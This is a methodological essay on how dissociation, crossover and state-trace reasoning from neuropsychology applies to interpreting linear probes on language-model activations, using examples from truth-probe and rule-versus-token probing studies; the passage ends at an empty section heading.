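Removing floors and ceilings doesn't solve the whole problem, as Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions*. He imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. The larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in the first condition, because psychologists use recall as a sign of something hidden, such as the quality of the stored information, and they rarely know how the two are related. Loftus drew four possible curves relating them. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster in the first condition.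 With another, it was equally fast in both, and with the last, it was slower. He assumed that no probability was exactly 0 or 1, so his argument didn't depend on scores hitting a limit.

Loftus concluded that if the relation between score and hidden quantity is only known to be monotonic, researchers can interpret only crossover interactions, where the order of two conditions reverses. Any other difference between two losses might disappear on another scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so the two increases differ when measured in travel time but not in speed. Wagenmakers and colleagues also found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the problem 33 years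 after Loftus described it.

The choice of scale determines which of the two probes the noise seems to damage more. When the noise halves d′, the hard concept loses more accuracy (0.150 against 0.065), but the easy concept loses more d′ (3 against 1), and both lose the same proportion of d′. Converting accuracies to d′ removes the ceiling, but deciding whether to measure damage by subtraction or by proportion still requires an argument about how the damage works. Proportion is the natural choice here only because the noise widens all the curves by the same factor.

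### When "no effect" is not sparing

No change of scale can remove a single dissociation in which one score does not change at all, provided that score always rises with the hidden quantity and never levels off. Under that condition, an unchanged score means that the hidden quantity has not changed either. But experiments can't establish that a score has not changed at all. *State-Trace Analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) credits this point to a 2003 analysis by the psychologist John Dunn, who showed that researchers can infer that a variable affects a task but never that it has no effect.

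Suppose that an edit to a model's activations lowers one probe's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 and another's from 0.95 to 0.93, and that each of the four figures comes from a separate set of 200 statements. The first loss is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.18. The second isn't, because its interval runs from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.03. That interval is compatible with a real loss of 7 points, so the data don't show that the edit spared the second concept. They also don't show that the edit harmed the first concept more, because the difference between the two losses is 0.08 and its interval, from −0.02 to 0.18, includes zero.

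Some researchers use Bayesian tests, which can measure evidence for no difference as well as evidence against it. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, uses this approach. Researchers can also decide in advance how large a loss would still count as sparing, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Either method can support the claim that an effect is small, which is often enough, but neither can show that it is zero.

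### Testing the gap between two scores

Clinicians traditionally diagnosed a classical dissociation when a patient was impaired on one task and normal on another. If the cut-off for impairment is 2 standard deviations below the healthy average, a patient who scores 2.1 standard deviations below average on faces and 1.9 below average on objects meets these criteria, although the two scores are nearly the same. In 2005, Crawford and Garthwaite proposed also requiring that the gap between the patient's two scores be unusual compared with the gaps found in healthy people. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* found in simulations that healthy controls often met the traditional criteria but seldom met Crawford and Garthwaite's.

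Their test uses the patient's two scores, the controls' average and standard deviation on each task, the number of controls, and the correlation between the controls' scores on the two tasks. The correlation matters because large gaps are rarer when people who do well on one task also tend to do well on the other. If both scores are in standard deviations and the correlation is ρ, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ) among healthy people. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1. A patient who scores −2.1 and −1.9 then has an ordinary gap of 0.2, while one who scores −3.5 and −0.5 has a gap of 3, which is three standard deviations. The full test also allows for the uncertainty from having few controls.

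*On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* applies the stricter standard. Two participants recognized faces poorly but scored in the normal range with houses, cars and other objects. The researchers treated this as only one of the premises for a dissociation and went on to test the difference between face and object performance. Their overall conclusion, stated in the subtitle, was "No Dissociation but a Systematic Association".

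Probing studies could borrow this test. Models have no exact counterpart to healthy controls, but researchers could make many random edits of the same size and measure the usual gap between two probes' losses. They would also need to correct for the number of comparisons, for example when comparing two concepts at all 32 layers of a model. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* ran 56 difference tests and lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.0009.

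Perfect scores are a problem here too, because if nearly all the controls score 100%, their standard deviation is close to zero and a patient's single mistake can look like an enormous deficit. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* instead used Fisher's exact test for tasks on which the researchers expected healthy people to make almost no errors.

A gap that passes these tests is real and unusual, but it can still be a resource artifact. In the example with the easy and hard tasks, damage to a single system produces a very large gap at r = 0.5.

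### How much a probe's score could have shown

A probe's score can also fall because the test data have become less informative, without any damage to the model's representation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The "floor" is the score that a simple description of the input already makes possible, and the "ceiling" is the best score possible from the full input. These are different from the floors and ceilings of psychology, which are the limits of a scale. Garg calls the distance between the two reference points the headroom, and reports how much of it a probe recovers:

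share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ. A probe predicted the total weight of the studies from the model's activations and was scored by R², the share of the variation that its predictions explained. When Garg switched to data in which measurement error dominated, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the gap between floor and ceiling before the switch and 0.82 after. If a second probe's score had held steady, a researcher looking only at raw scores would have seen a single dissociation and could have mistaken the change in the data for damage to the model's representation.

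Garg also calculated floors for Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets by training simple classifiers to predict truth from the words and short strings of letters in each statement, without a language model. Their accuracy was near chance (0.5) on most datasets, including plain city statements (0.46) and negated ones (0.45), and somewhat higher on plain translations (0.65) and common claims (0.62). But it was 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller, because the wording of these statements predicts whether they are true. For example, a statement that starts with "ninety-six is larger than" is probably true. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on such statements therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

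Tests on a dataset other than the training set are more informative, because verbal cues often don't carry over. The table compares the accuracies of the text-only classifiers with those Marks and Tegmark published for probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
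| cities, plain and negated | negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities, plain | cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, wording doesn't help, and the probes recover over 90% of the headroom if the ceiling is 1. That is good evidence that they read something the model contributes. In the bottom row, a probe trained on "larger than" got only 7% of the "smaller than" statements right with the 13B model. The text-only classifier got every one of them wrong, presumably because a large first number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false. The probe may have learned the same shortcut, so its failure doesn't show that the model represents the truth of the two kinds of statement separately. The 70B result, which is close to chance, doesn't fit the shortcut explanation as well.

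The results on negated cities are less clear. The dataset repeats every plain statement with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that memorised which city went with which country would get the negated versions wrong. Garg's chosen classifier did this to some extent, but a simpler linear one scored 0.47. The 70B probe's score of 0.37 therefore looks like the result of a verbal shortcut only when compared with the first classifier.

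Dividing by the headroom can also create apparent dissociations when the headroom is very small. Garg examined published probes that read a user's education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, while the text-only classifiers scored 0.97 and 0.96. Dividing these differences of about one point by the headroom gives recovered shares of −0.24 for education and 0.14 for socioeconomic status. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

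### Controls for unequal difficulty

Researchers can answer the resource objection most directly by matching the two concepts for difficulty before the damage. They should match them at a score well below perfect. A probe with a d′ of 6 and one with a d′ of 12 will usually both score perfectly on 200 items, but halving d′ lowers the first probe's accuracy to 0.933 and leaves the second's at 0.999. Matching at a lower score avoids this problem, but it only guarantees that the performance/resource curves meet at one point. For example, if r is the available resource and two tasks score r and r², both score 1 when r is 1, but they score 0.5 and 0.25 when r is halved.

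Testing several strengths of damage reveals more of each curve. Lashley's results would have looked different at 10%, 30% and 60% damage. If the supposedly spared score falls under heavier damage, a shared resource is a natural explanation. If it stays the same while the other score falls to chance, a shared resource can explain the result only if the spared task needs almost none of it, which is less likely but still possible. However, very strong edits can disrupt a model's processing in general. A second kind of damage with the opposite effect would rule out a single shared resource if the scores cross over, but it would not rule out explanations with more than one resource.

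Baselines computed from the text alone address a different problem, that the text of one test set may reveal more about the labels than the text of another. They are easy to compute because they need only the statements, their labels and the train-test split. But a better classifier than the ones Garg used might find more cues. Text-only baselines also can't rule out correlates that take knowledge of the world to detect, so a probe could beat them by a wide margin and still be detecting likelihood.

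## Double dissociations and the explanations they leave open

Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. In 1955, Teuber asked what would show that such damage affects vision in particular. As Davies explains, Teuber didn't think it was enough for the same patients to do well at telling things apart by touch, because sight might just be easier to disrupt. Better evidence would come from other patients, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not sight. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

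In his definition, each patient performs normally on the task that the other finds hard, and the two have damage in different parts of the brain. Psychologists later dropped the condition about location because they wanted to identify parts of the mind rather than brain regions.

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof". The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that this was too strong. He later described the argument from double dissociation as pragmatic, "but no less valuable for that".

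### HM and KF

HM could no longer store new events after his surgery, and his case fitted the view that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The case of KF, whose left parietal lobe was damaged by a severe head injury, did not fit that view. When KF was given two digits to repeat, he could recall only the first, and he also did badly with letters and words. Yet his long-term learning, which psychologists tested with pairs of items, was normal.

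If everything in long-term memory had to pass through short-term memory, KF should have struggled with both. When the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, he replied that such a case was "theoretically impossible". They then studied KF together, and the case moved opinion towards models with a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken words.

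KF's case alone contradicted the one-route model. But KF's results alone could also be explained by mild damage to a single memory system, if repeating digits were harder than long-term learning. HM's case makes this explanation unlikely, because he had the opposite problem. Together, the two cases are good evidence that short-term and long-term memory each depend on something the other doesn't require, but they don't show that the two are completely separate.

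### Two patterns under one name

Shallice noticed that psychologists were using "double dissociation" for two different patterns. In one, each patient does better on a different task. In the invented scores below, for example, patient A does better on task 1 and patient B does better on task 2.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Patient B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

But A scores higher than B on both tasks, so B may just have more of the same damage. Suppose both tasks depend on one resource r, where 1 is the healthy amount. The score on task 2 is r, so it declines steadily as damage increases. The score on task 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−14.7(r − 0.4))), which stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply.

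| Resource r | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 (patient A) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 (patient B) | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The other pattern is a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on a different task. HM and KF fit this pattern because HM repeated more digits and KF learned new material better.

A single resource can't produce a crossover if having more of it never lowers a score. If A beats B on task 1, A must have more of the resource, so A must do at least as well as B on task 2.

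This argument uses only the order of the patients on each task, so it holds under any change of scale that preserves that order. This is why Loftus accepted crossovers as interpretable. The argument also holds if one task is much harder than the other, because it doesn't require comparing a score on task 1 with a score on task 2.

Davies points out that even Teuber's requirement of normal performance on one task and impaired performance on the other doesn't guarantee a reliable crossover. Suppose the cut-off for impairment is 2 standard deviations below the healthy average. Patient A scores −1.9 on task 1 and −4.0 on task 2, and patient B scores −2.1 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, with a large gap between the two scores. But the patients differ by only 0.2 on task 1, which could easily be measurement error. If their true scores on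 task 1 are equal, B may have less damage to the same single system, and the difference in damage may not affect task 1. Researchers therefore need to test the difference between the patients on each task, as well as the gap between each patient's own scores.

### What a crossover leaves open

Two tasks that show a crossover may share nearly everything, although the simplest explanation is that each has its own system. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines inferring the structure of the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. It would be a mistake to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because the process is the same except for some small difference in chemistry, probably at a late stage. Even an extreme crossover may reflect only a tiny specialised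 component for each task.

A double dissociation doesn't require even those tiny components. Chater's next example is a pair of athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and one from putting the shot. Each can still do the other's event fairly well. Both events use the whole body and the same hand, but they put pressure on different parts of the skin. Davies describes the general case as two tasks that use the same two parts, with each task depending more on a different part. For example, let m₁ and m₂ be the fractions of the two parts that still work, and suppose that the score is m₁² × m₂ on task 1 and m₁ × m₂² on task 2.

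| Damage | m₁ | m₂ | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of part 1 lost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half of part 2 lost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two kinds of damage produce a crossover, although neither task has a part of its own.

The same explanation could apply to truth probes. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests on Llama, Marks/Bürger Lie outperformed Zou RepE on the likelihood set, but Zou RepE did better on the persona-belief set. This crossover doesn't show that the probes detect two separate representations of truth, because both could be weighting the same few features of the activations differently.

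A double dissociation could also arise between two tasks that use the same parts to the same degree, solely because the tasks differ in which parts can be replaced. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally stand up and use their dominant hand for both. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the other hand but can't write well with it. Someone who injures their legs can still write sitting on a chair but can't reach the fruit.

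Finally, there may be no separate parts. Shallice's example is two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse pattern. Different cells handle the two positions, but they belong to one continuous map, and it would make little sense to call the cells at 9 degrees a separate system.

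### Damaging systems whose parts are known

Critics of the standard inference also built artificial systems, damaged them and compared the results with the known design. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a neural network that reads printed words by working out their meanings. The network simulates a reading disorder in which patients read concrete words better than abstract ones. Warrington had described a patient with the opposite pattern.

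The network, as Davies describes it, works in two steps. Connections running forward from the letters produce a rough estimate of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then pulls that estimate towards the exact meaning. Every connection is used in reading both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tend to occur together, so in training the network learns a stronger pull towards the meanings of concrete words.

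When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the next layer, the network became very bad at abstract words but remained relatively good at concrete ones, because the clean-up loop could still correct a poor first output for a concrete word. When he instead removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network did worse on concrete words, because it had relied more on the loop for those.

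Plaut's network has two pathways with different jobs, and the double dissociation reflects that difference. Someone who inferred from the dissociation that the network has two distinct parts would be right, but neither part is a module for concrete words or for abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* describes several models of this type, in which a single system processes two categories but relies more on one part for the first category and more on another part for the second. A double dissociation may not even require damage to different pathways. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, report that random damage to a single pathway in such a network can produce either deficit.

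Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, went further and relied on chance alone. They trained a network with one hidden layer to turn 2,280 nouns into plurals and 946 verbs into past tenses. Only 26 of the nouns and 122 of the verbs were irregular. They damaged this network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. They expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score.

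Every copy received the same amount of damage, but the effects varied widely. Scores for regular verbs and for irregular nouns each formed a lopsided bell curve. The two scores were only partly correlated, so some damaged copies did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compare this to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most patients have unremarkable mixtures of symptoms, but the ones who appear in journals are the rare cases at the edges of the distribution.

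Some of this variation may come from the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got 20 of the 26 right, so a single word changed the normalised score by 5 percentage points. Damage sometimes raised a score above 100%. The comparison of regular with irregular verbs is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses far more words, and it produced almost no extreme cases in one direction.

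Plunkett and Bandelow repeated the experiment in 2006 with 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. Davies reports the results for a strict definition of dissociation, which required at least 95% of normal performance on one kind of verb and at most 50% on the other. In 126 damaged copies, performance was preserved on regular verbs and impaired on irregular verbs. Only one copy showed the reverse. A network with a single route therefore produced a double dissociation, but a researcher who knew how lopsided the counts were would have had reason to doubt that it had two routes. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that damage to a two-route network would produce more equal numbers.

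#### A circuit with seven gates

Chater and Ganis chose a circuit simple enough to damage piece by piece. It is a type of flip-flop, the component that stores one bit in a computer's memory, and it has seven logic gates. Its input is a sequence of the letters a and b. When a control signal is on, the output repeats each letter as it arrives, a task they call repetition. When the signal goes off, the output stays at the last letter, whatever letters follow, a task they call rehearsal.

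They cut each wire in turn and also damaged the gates. They broke four gates in several ways, for example by fixing the output at 0 or 1, and the other three in only one way. Five of these lesions abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both. A psychologist who saw only these counts might propose a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a decision system that chooses between them. Damage to the decision system would explain the 16 cases where both abilities were lost.

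Both tasks need both halves of the circuit. One half lets new letters in or blocks them, and the other holds the current letter. After the lesions that abolished only repetition, the output could still change from a to b but not back, so it stuck at b after the first b in the sequence. After the lesions that abolished only rehearsal, the circuit still copied letters but produced the same fixed letter whenever it had to hold one.

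The errors were more informative than the counts. One lesion made the circuit produce the opposite of each letter, so that "aabab" became "bbaba", and made its output alternate endlessly during rehearsal. Chater and Ganis note that the psychologist's diagram does not explain these errors.

They also argue against treating damage as the loss of some amount of a resource. For example, one gate in the circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. There are 16 possible rules for turning two binary inputs into one binary output, and damage could make the gate follow any of them. Two lesions could leave the gate correct equally often but affect the two tasks very differently.

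#### One number, two opposite effects

A crossover can even come from a single quantity, if more of that quantity helps one task and harms the other. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that draws loops and spirals. It computes each number in a sequence from the two before it:

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each number against the one before it gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. The healthy network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage multiplies both values by the same factor. If a lesion removes mostly excitatory connections, the factor might be 0.95, which lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network draws spirals even when it should draw loops. If a lesion removes mostly inhibitory connections, the factor might be 1.05, and the network draws only loops.

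Shallice had argued that a distributed network was unlikely to show a double dissociation if no single unit had much influence and the damaged units weren't chosen to produce one. Ganis and Chater designed their network to meet both conditions. The argument against a single resource doesn't apply to it, because raising λ can make a score worse, while having more of a resource in Shallice's sense never does. Ganis and Chater suggest that asking for both tasks at once could expose such a system. Their network has only one value of λ at a time, so it can't draw a loop and a spiral together.

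### Inference to the best explanation

The psychologist Max Coltheart and the philosopher Martin Davies defended the use of double dissociations in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003), and Davies later developed the defence at length. He accepts that a double dissociation doesn't logically imply separate modules, but argues that it doesn't need to, because no evidence in any science logically implies the theory that explains it. Neuropsychologists choose the best available explanation, so a double dissociation only has to support one theory more than another.

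Shallice himself complained that psychologists had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems "as almost having the force of a logical inference". To choose the best explanation, they needed rivals to compare it with, and for a long time they had few. Davies thinks the simulations changed this. Before them, a diagram with a separate box for each task was often the only developed explanation of a double dissociation, so psychologists accepted it largely by default.

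The defence keeps the idea that a double dissociation can be strong evidence, and Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how strong. For a two-route theory and a one-route theory,

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds are the probability of the two-route theory divided by that of the one-route theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the double dissociation if there are two routes, divided by its probability if there is only one route.

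Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's network to estimate the probability under one route at about 1.3 in a million, which is the chance that two lesions picked at random from the 13,720 will be one of the 126 and the single opposite case. The probability under two routes is unknown, but he suggests measuring it in a network with one route trained only on regular verbs and the other only on irregular ones. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be about 75. A two-route theory that started out a thousand times less probable than its rival would then still be about 13 times less probable.

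The estimate applies to two patients picked at random, whereas neuropsychologists look for striking cases. Anyone who examined all 13,720 damaged networks would certainly have found the double dissociation. The number of comparisons behind a reported crossover therefore matters. Someone who measures two probes at 32 layers can look for a crossover in 496 pairs of layers.

Researchers have developed competing explanations for a double dissociation in reading aloud. Some patients read regular words and made-up words such as "slint" well but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others read real words well, including irregular ones, but can't read made-up words. Coltheart's model explains this with one route that looks up known words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule. A rival model has a direct route from print to sound that handles every kind of word, and a second route through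 meaning. A network implementing one version of the direct route learned to pronounce all 2,998 words it was trained on and read made-up words about as well as healthy adults.

On the rival model, patients misread "pint" because their direct route never fully learned the irregular words and relied on help from the route through meaning, which they have now lost. This would explain why the problem often accompanies a loss of knowledge about what words mean. But some patients have lost this knowledge and still read irregular words normally. The model's supporters reply that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before they fell ill. Coltheart considers this reply circular, and there may be no record of how a patient read before the illness to check it against. Both sides accept the double dissociation, so the choice between the models depends on other evidence.

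Davies adds that a theory with separate systems doesn't predict a double dissociation either. The systems might lie so close together in the brain that no injury could damage one without the other. Failing to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence for a single system.

### Rule and token probes

Few probing studies use the term "double dissociation", but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They wanted to know where a model turns particular words into abstract patterns. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words but both follow the pattern ABBA. Each test sequence contained two complete examples of a pattern, followed by the first three words of a third.

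At every layer, the researchers used one linear probe to predict which of six patterns the sequence followed (the rule) and another to predict its last visible word (the token). They trained the rule probe on one vocabulary and tested it on another with no words in common. They wrote that a representation of the rule "should show a double dissociation", with high accuracy for rules and lower accuracy for tokens.

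As stated, this criterion compares two probes at the same layer, so it doesn't require a crossover. A layer could meet it just because tokens are harder to predict than rules. With six possible rules, guessing the rule would be right one time in six, but if the vocabulary had 20 words, guessing the token would be right one time in 20.

Their results for the main model, Qwen3-8B-Base, are stronger than the criterion requires. They report that rule accuracy rises in the middle layers while token accuracy falls in about the same range. If we treat layers as patients and probes as tasks, this is a crossover, with higher accuracy in the middle layers for rules and in the outer layers for tokens. The crossover rules out the explanation that some layers carry a clearer signal about everything.

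The case is weaker for the other models. For Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues say only that token accuracy "does not show the same pattern" as rule accuracy, and they describe Qwen3-14B similarly. If token accuracy stays level while rule accuracy rises, the result is a single dissociation. They also plot the accuracies as curves without discussing the size of the differences. Each vocabulary had 120 sequences, so an accuracy of 0.5 in one direction of testing has a margin of error of about 0.09, and small differences between layers could be noise.

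Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain the crossover in the main model by proposing that the middle layers convert information about words into information about rules. Assuming the crossover is real, several other explanations remain possible.

One explanation is that the middle layers leave the token information where it was. The probes read each layer's update, meaning the activation after the layer minus the activation before it, rather than the full activation. The token to be predicted is the last word of the prompt, and the probes read the updates at that word's position, where it enters the model directly. If an early layer has already made the word easy to read, a middle layer doesn't have to write it again. Token accuracy on the updates would then fall even if the word remained perfectly readable in the full activation. Probing the full activations with the same labels would test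 this.

The results could also differ because the researchers tested the two probes differently. The rule probe had to work on a new vocabulary, but the token probe was trained and tested within one vocabulary because the other contained different words. The outer layers could therefore represent the rule, but differently for different words, which would lower the rule probe's accuracy there. Poulis and colleagues' probes failed similarly when trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones, although new probes trained on negated statements did well. Training and testing a rule probe within one vocabulary would help show whether the outer layers lack the rule or represent it differently for different words.

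The rule probe may also succeed without detecting the whole rule. The six patterns are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so the three visible words of the last example already narrow the choice to two. A probe that detected only which of those three words were the same would get half the sequences right, three times the rate of guessing. Much of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from middle layers that represent matches among the visible words but not how the pattern ends. Only accuracy above 0.5 would be evidence about the full rule.

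Even if tests ruled out all of these explanations, the rule and the token could still depend on mostly the same parts of the model. The same neurons might contribute to both, to different degrees, as in the example with two shared parts. Also, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers, the change from words to rules could be gradual, without a separate stage for each.

Unlike Teuber's design, the study also produces its crossover without damaging anything. Reading information from the layers of an intact model is closer to scanning a healthy brain than to testing a patient. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022) argues that brain activity is weaker evidence of structure than dissociations in patients are. Chater thinks many of his objections apply to both. Two tasks that activate different places in the brain may still share nearly all of their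 machinery.

In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues did damage their models, by removing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by how much each seemed to combine information instead of preserving it. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell fastest when they removed the heads that combined the most, more slowly when they removed random heads, and slowest when they removed the heads that preserved the most. This suggests that the combining heads matter more for mathematics. But with only one task, the experiment can't show a dissociation of either kind. To show one, they would also need a task on which removing the preserving heads does more harm, such as copying a word from the prompt.

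## Reversed association and state-trace analysis

A crossover between two measures rules out a single resource only if having more of the resource never lowers a score. Probe scores don't reliably meet that condition. Reversing a probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1 and any increase in the score into a decrease, although the probe still reads the same signal from the activations. If two probes read the same signal with opposite signs, anything that strengthens the signal raises one score and lowers the other.

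Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They also thought the usual reasoning assumed that each variable in an experiment affects some processes and leaves the others alone, an assumption most psychologists would reject. They proposed looking instead for reversed association, which is any non-monotonic relation between two measures. The measures move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

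### Why a single latent variable can't produce one

Suppose each condition of an experiment, such as a kind of brain damage or a set of test statements, affects two measures only by setting one hidden number, θ, which psychologists call a latent variable. The measures are x = g₁(θ) and y = g₂(θ). We assume only that g₁ and g₂ are monotonic. Their exact forms and the way the conditions set θ can be unknown.

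If both functions rise with θ, the argument has three steps:

1. Take any two conditions, A and B, where x is higher in A.
2. θ must also be higher in A. If it were equal or lower, x would be equal or lower too, because g₁ never falls as θ rises.
3. Since θ is higher in A, y can't be lower in A, because g₂ never falls either.

So no pair of conditions can move the two measures in opposite directions. If g₂ falls as θ rises, y can't be higher in A, and then no pair of conditions can move the measures in the same direction. If g₁ falls, replacing θ with −θ gives one of these two cases. With one latent variable, then, either every pair of conditions moves the measures in the same direction or every pair moves them in opposite directions, apart from ties. A reversed association contains both kinds of pair, so anyone who finds one has to give up either the single latent variable or the assumption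 that both functions are monotonic.

A reversed association requires at least three conditions. Two conditions make only one pair, so they can't show one, however extreme the crossover. Reversing a probe's sign can't create or destroy a reversed association, because it only swaps the pairs of conditions where the two measures change in the same direction with the pairs where they change in opposite directions.

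### State-trace plots

Donald Bamber introduced a graphical version of this reasoning in 1979. A state-trace plot has one measure on each axis and one point for each condition. As the latent variable changes, the point moves along a curve, so if nothing else varies, all the points lie on that curve.

For example, psychologists might ask whether turning pictures upside down affects memory for faces and for houses through a single latent variable, such as memory strength. The table gives invented accuracies.

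| Pictures | Study time | Faces | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.5 s | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Upright | 1 s | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Upright | 2 s | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Upside down | 1 s | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Upside down | 2 s | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Upside down | 4 s | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The psychologists vary study time only because more time should improve memory for both faces and houses, so that each set of three points traces a rising curve. On a plot with memory for faces on the horizontal axis and memory for houses on the vertical axis, the upside-down curve lies above the upright one. Memory strength alone can't explain why people who saw upright pictures for one second did slightly better on faces but much worse on houses than people who saw upside-down pictures for four seconds.

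The two curves have to overlap on at least one axis. If everyone had seen the upside-down pictures for half a second, all of their points might have fallen below and to the left of the upright ones. A single rising curve could then have passed through both groups, even if turning the pictures upside down had an effect of its own. Yeates and colleagues treat a plot without overlap as inconclusive. Showing the harder pictures for longer, as in the table, can create overlap.

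Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, distinguish four shapes that a plot can have.

| Shape | Could one latent variable produce it? |
|---|---|
| One curve that only rises or only falls | Yes |
| One curve that both rises and falls | Yes, if at least one measure isn't monotonic |
| Two separate curves | No |
| Points that fill a region | No |

The table depends on the assumptions that small changes in the latent variable cause only small changes in the scores, and that two different values never give the same pair of scores. Bamber originally asked whether the points lie on one curve of any kind, so he didn't need monotonicity. Many later researchers have asked only whether the curve is monotonic. That is easier to test because an experiment produces only a few points, which rarely show whether two groups of points belong to separate curves or to one curve with an untested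 stretch in the middle.

A monotonic plot doesn't prove that there is only one latent variable. In *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*, Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019) point out that there may be two, which the chosen conditions happen to affect in the same way. They describe a prominent study of people's judgements about their own memory that reported separate monotonic plots for different levels of a third variable. When other researchers analysed all the variables together, the plot was no longer monotonic.

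### Telling a reversal from noise

Noise easily produces reversed associations. Three conditions can fall in six orders on each measure. For any order on one measure, only the same order and its reverse on the other are monotonic with it, and the remaining four give a reversed association. If the scores were pure noise, two-thirds of experiments with three conditions would therefore show one.

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, notes that four significant differences are enough to establish a reversed association. Both measures must differ in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. He adds that few brain-imaging studies have met this standard.

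Order-based tests use all the conditions at once. *A statistical test of the equality of latent orders* (Kalish, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) describes one based on monotonic regression, which finds the scores closest to the data that put the conditions in the same order on both measures. If even those scores fit the data worse than noise could explain, the researchers reject the shared order.

Bayesian tests can also provide evidence for a single latent variable. One approach starts with every order equally likely and calculates how much the data raise or lower the probability of the monotonic ones. The number of conditions limits how strong this evidence can be. With three conditions, a third of the orders are monotonic, so the data can at most triple their probability. With five conditions, only 2 of the 120 orders are monotonic, so the data can make them up to 60 times more probable.

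Sadil and colleagues pointed out that most tests available at the time assumed that errors on the two measures were independent. The errors are often related, because some words are easy to remember on either measure, and someone who concentrates on one task may neglect the other. Ignoring these links can bias a test towards the wrong conclusion, especially with little data.

### Two truth probes on three test sets

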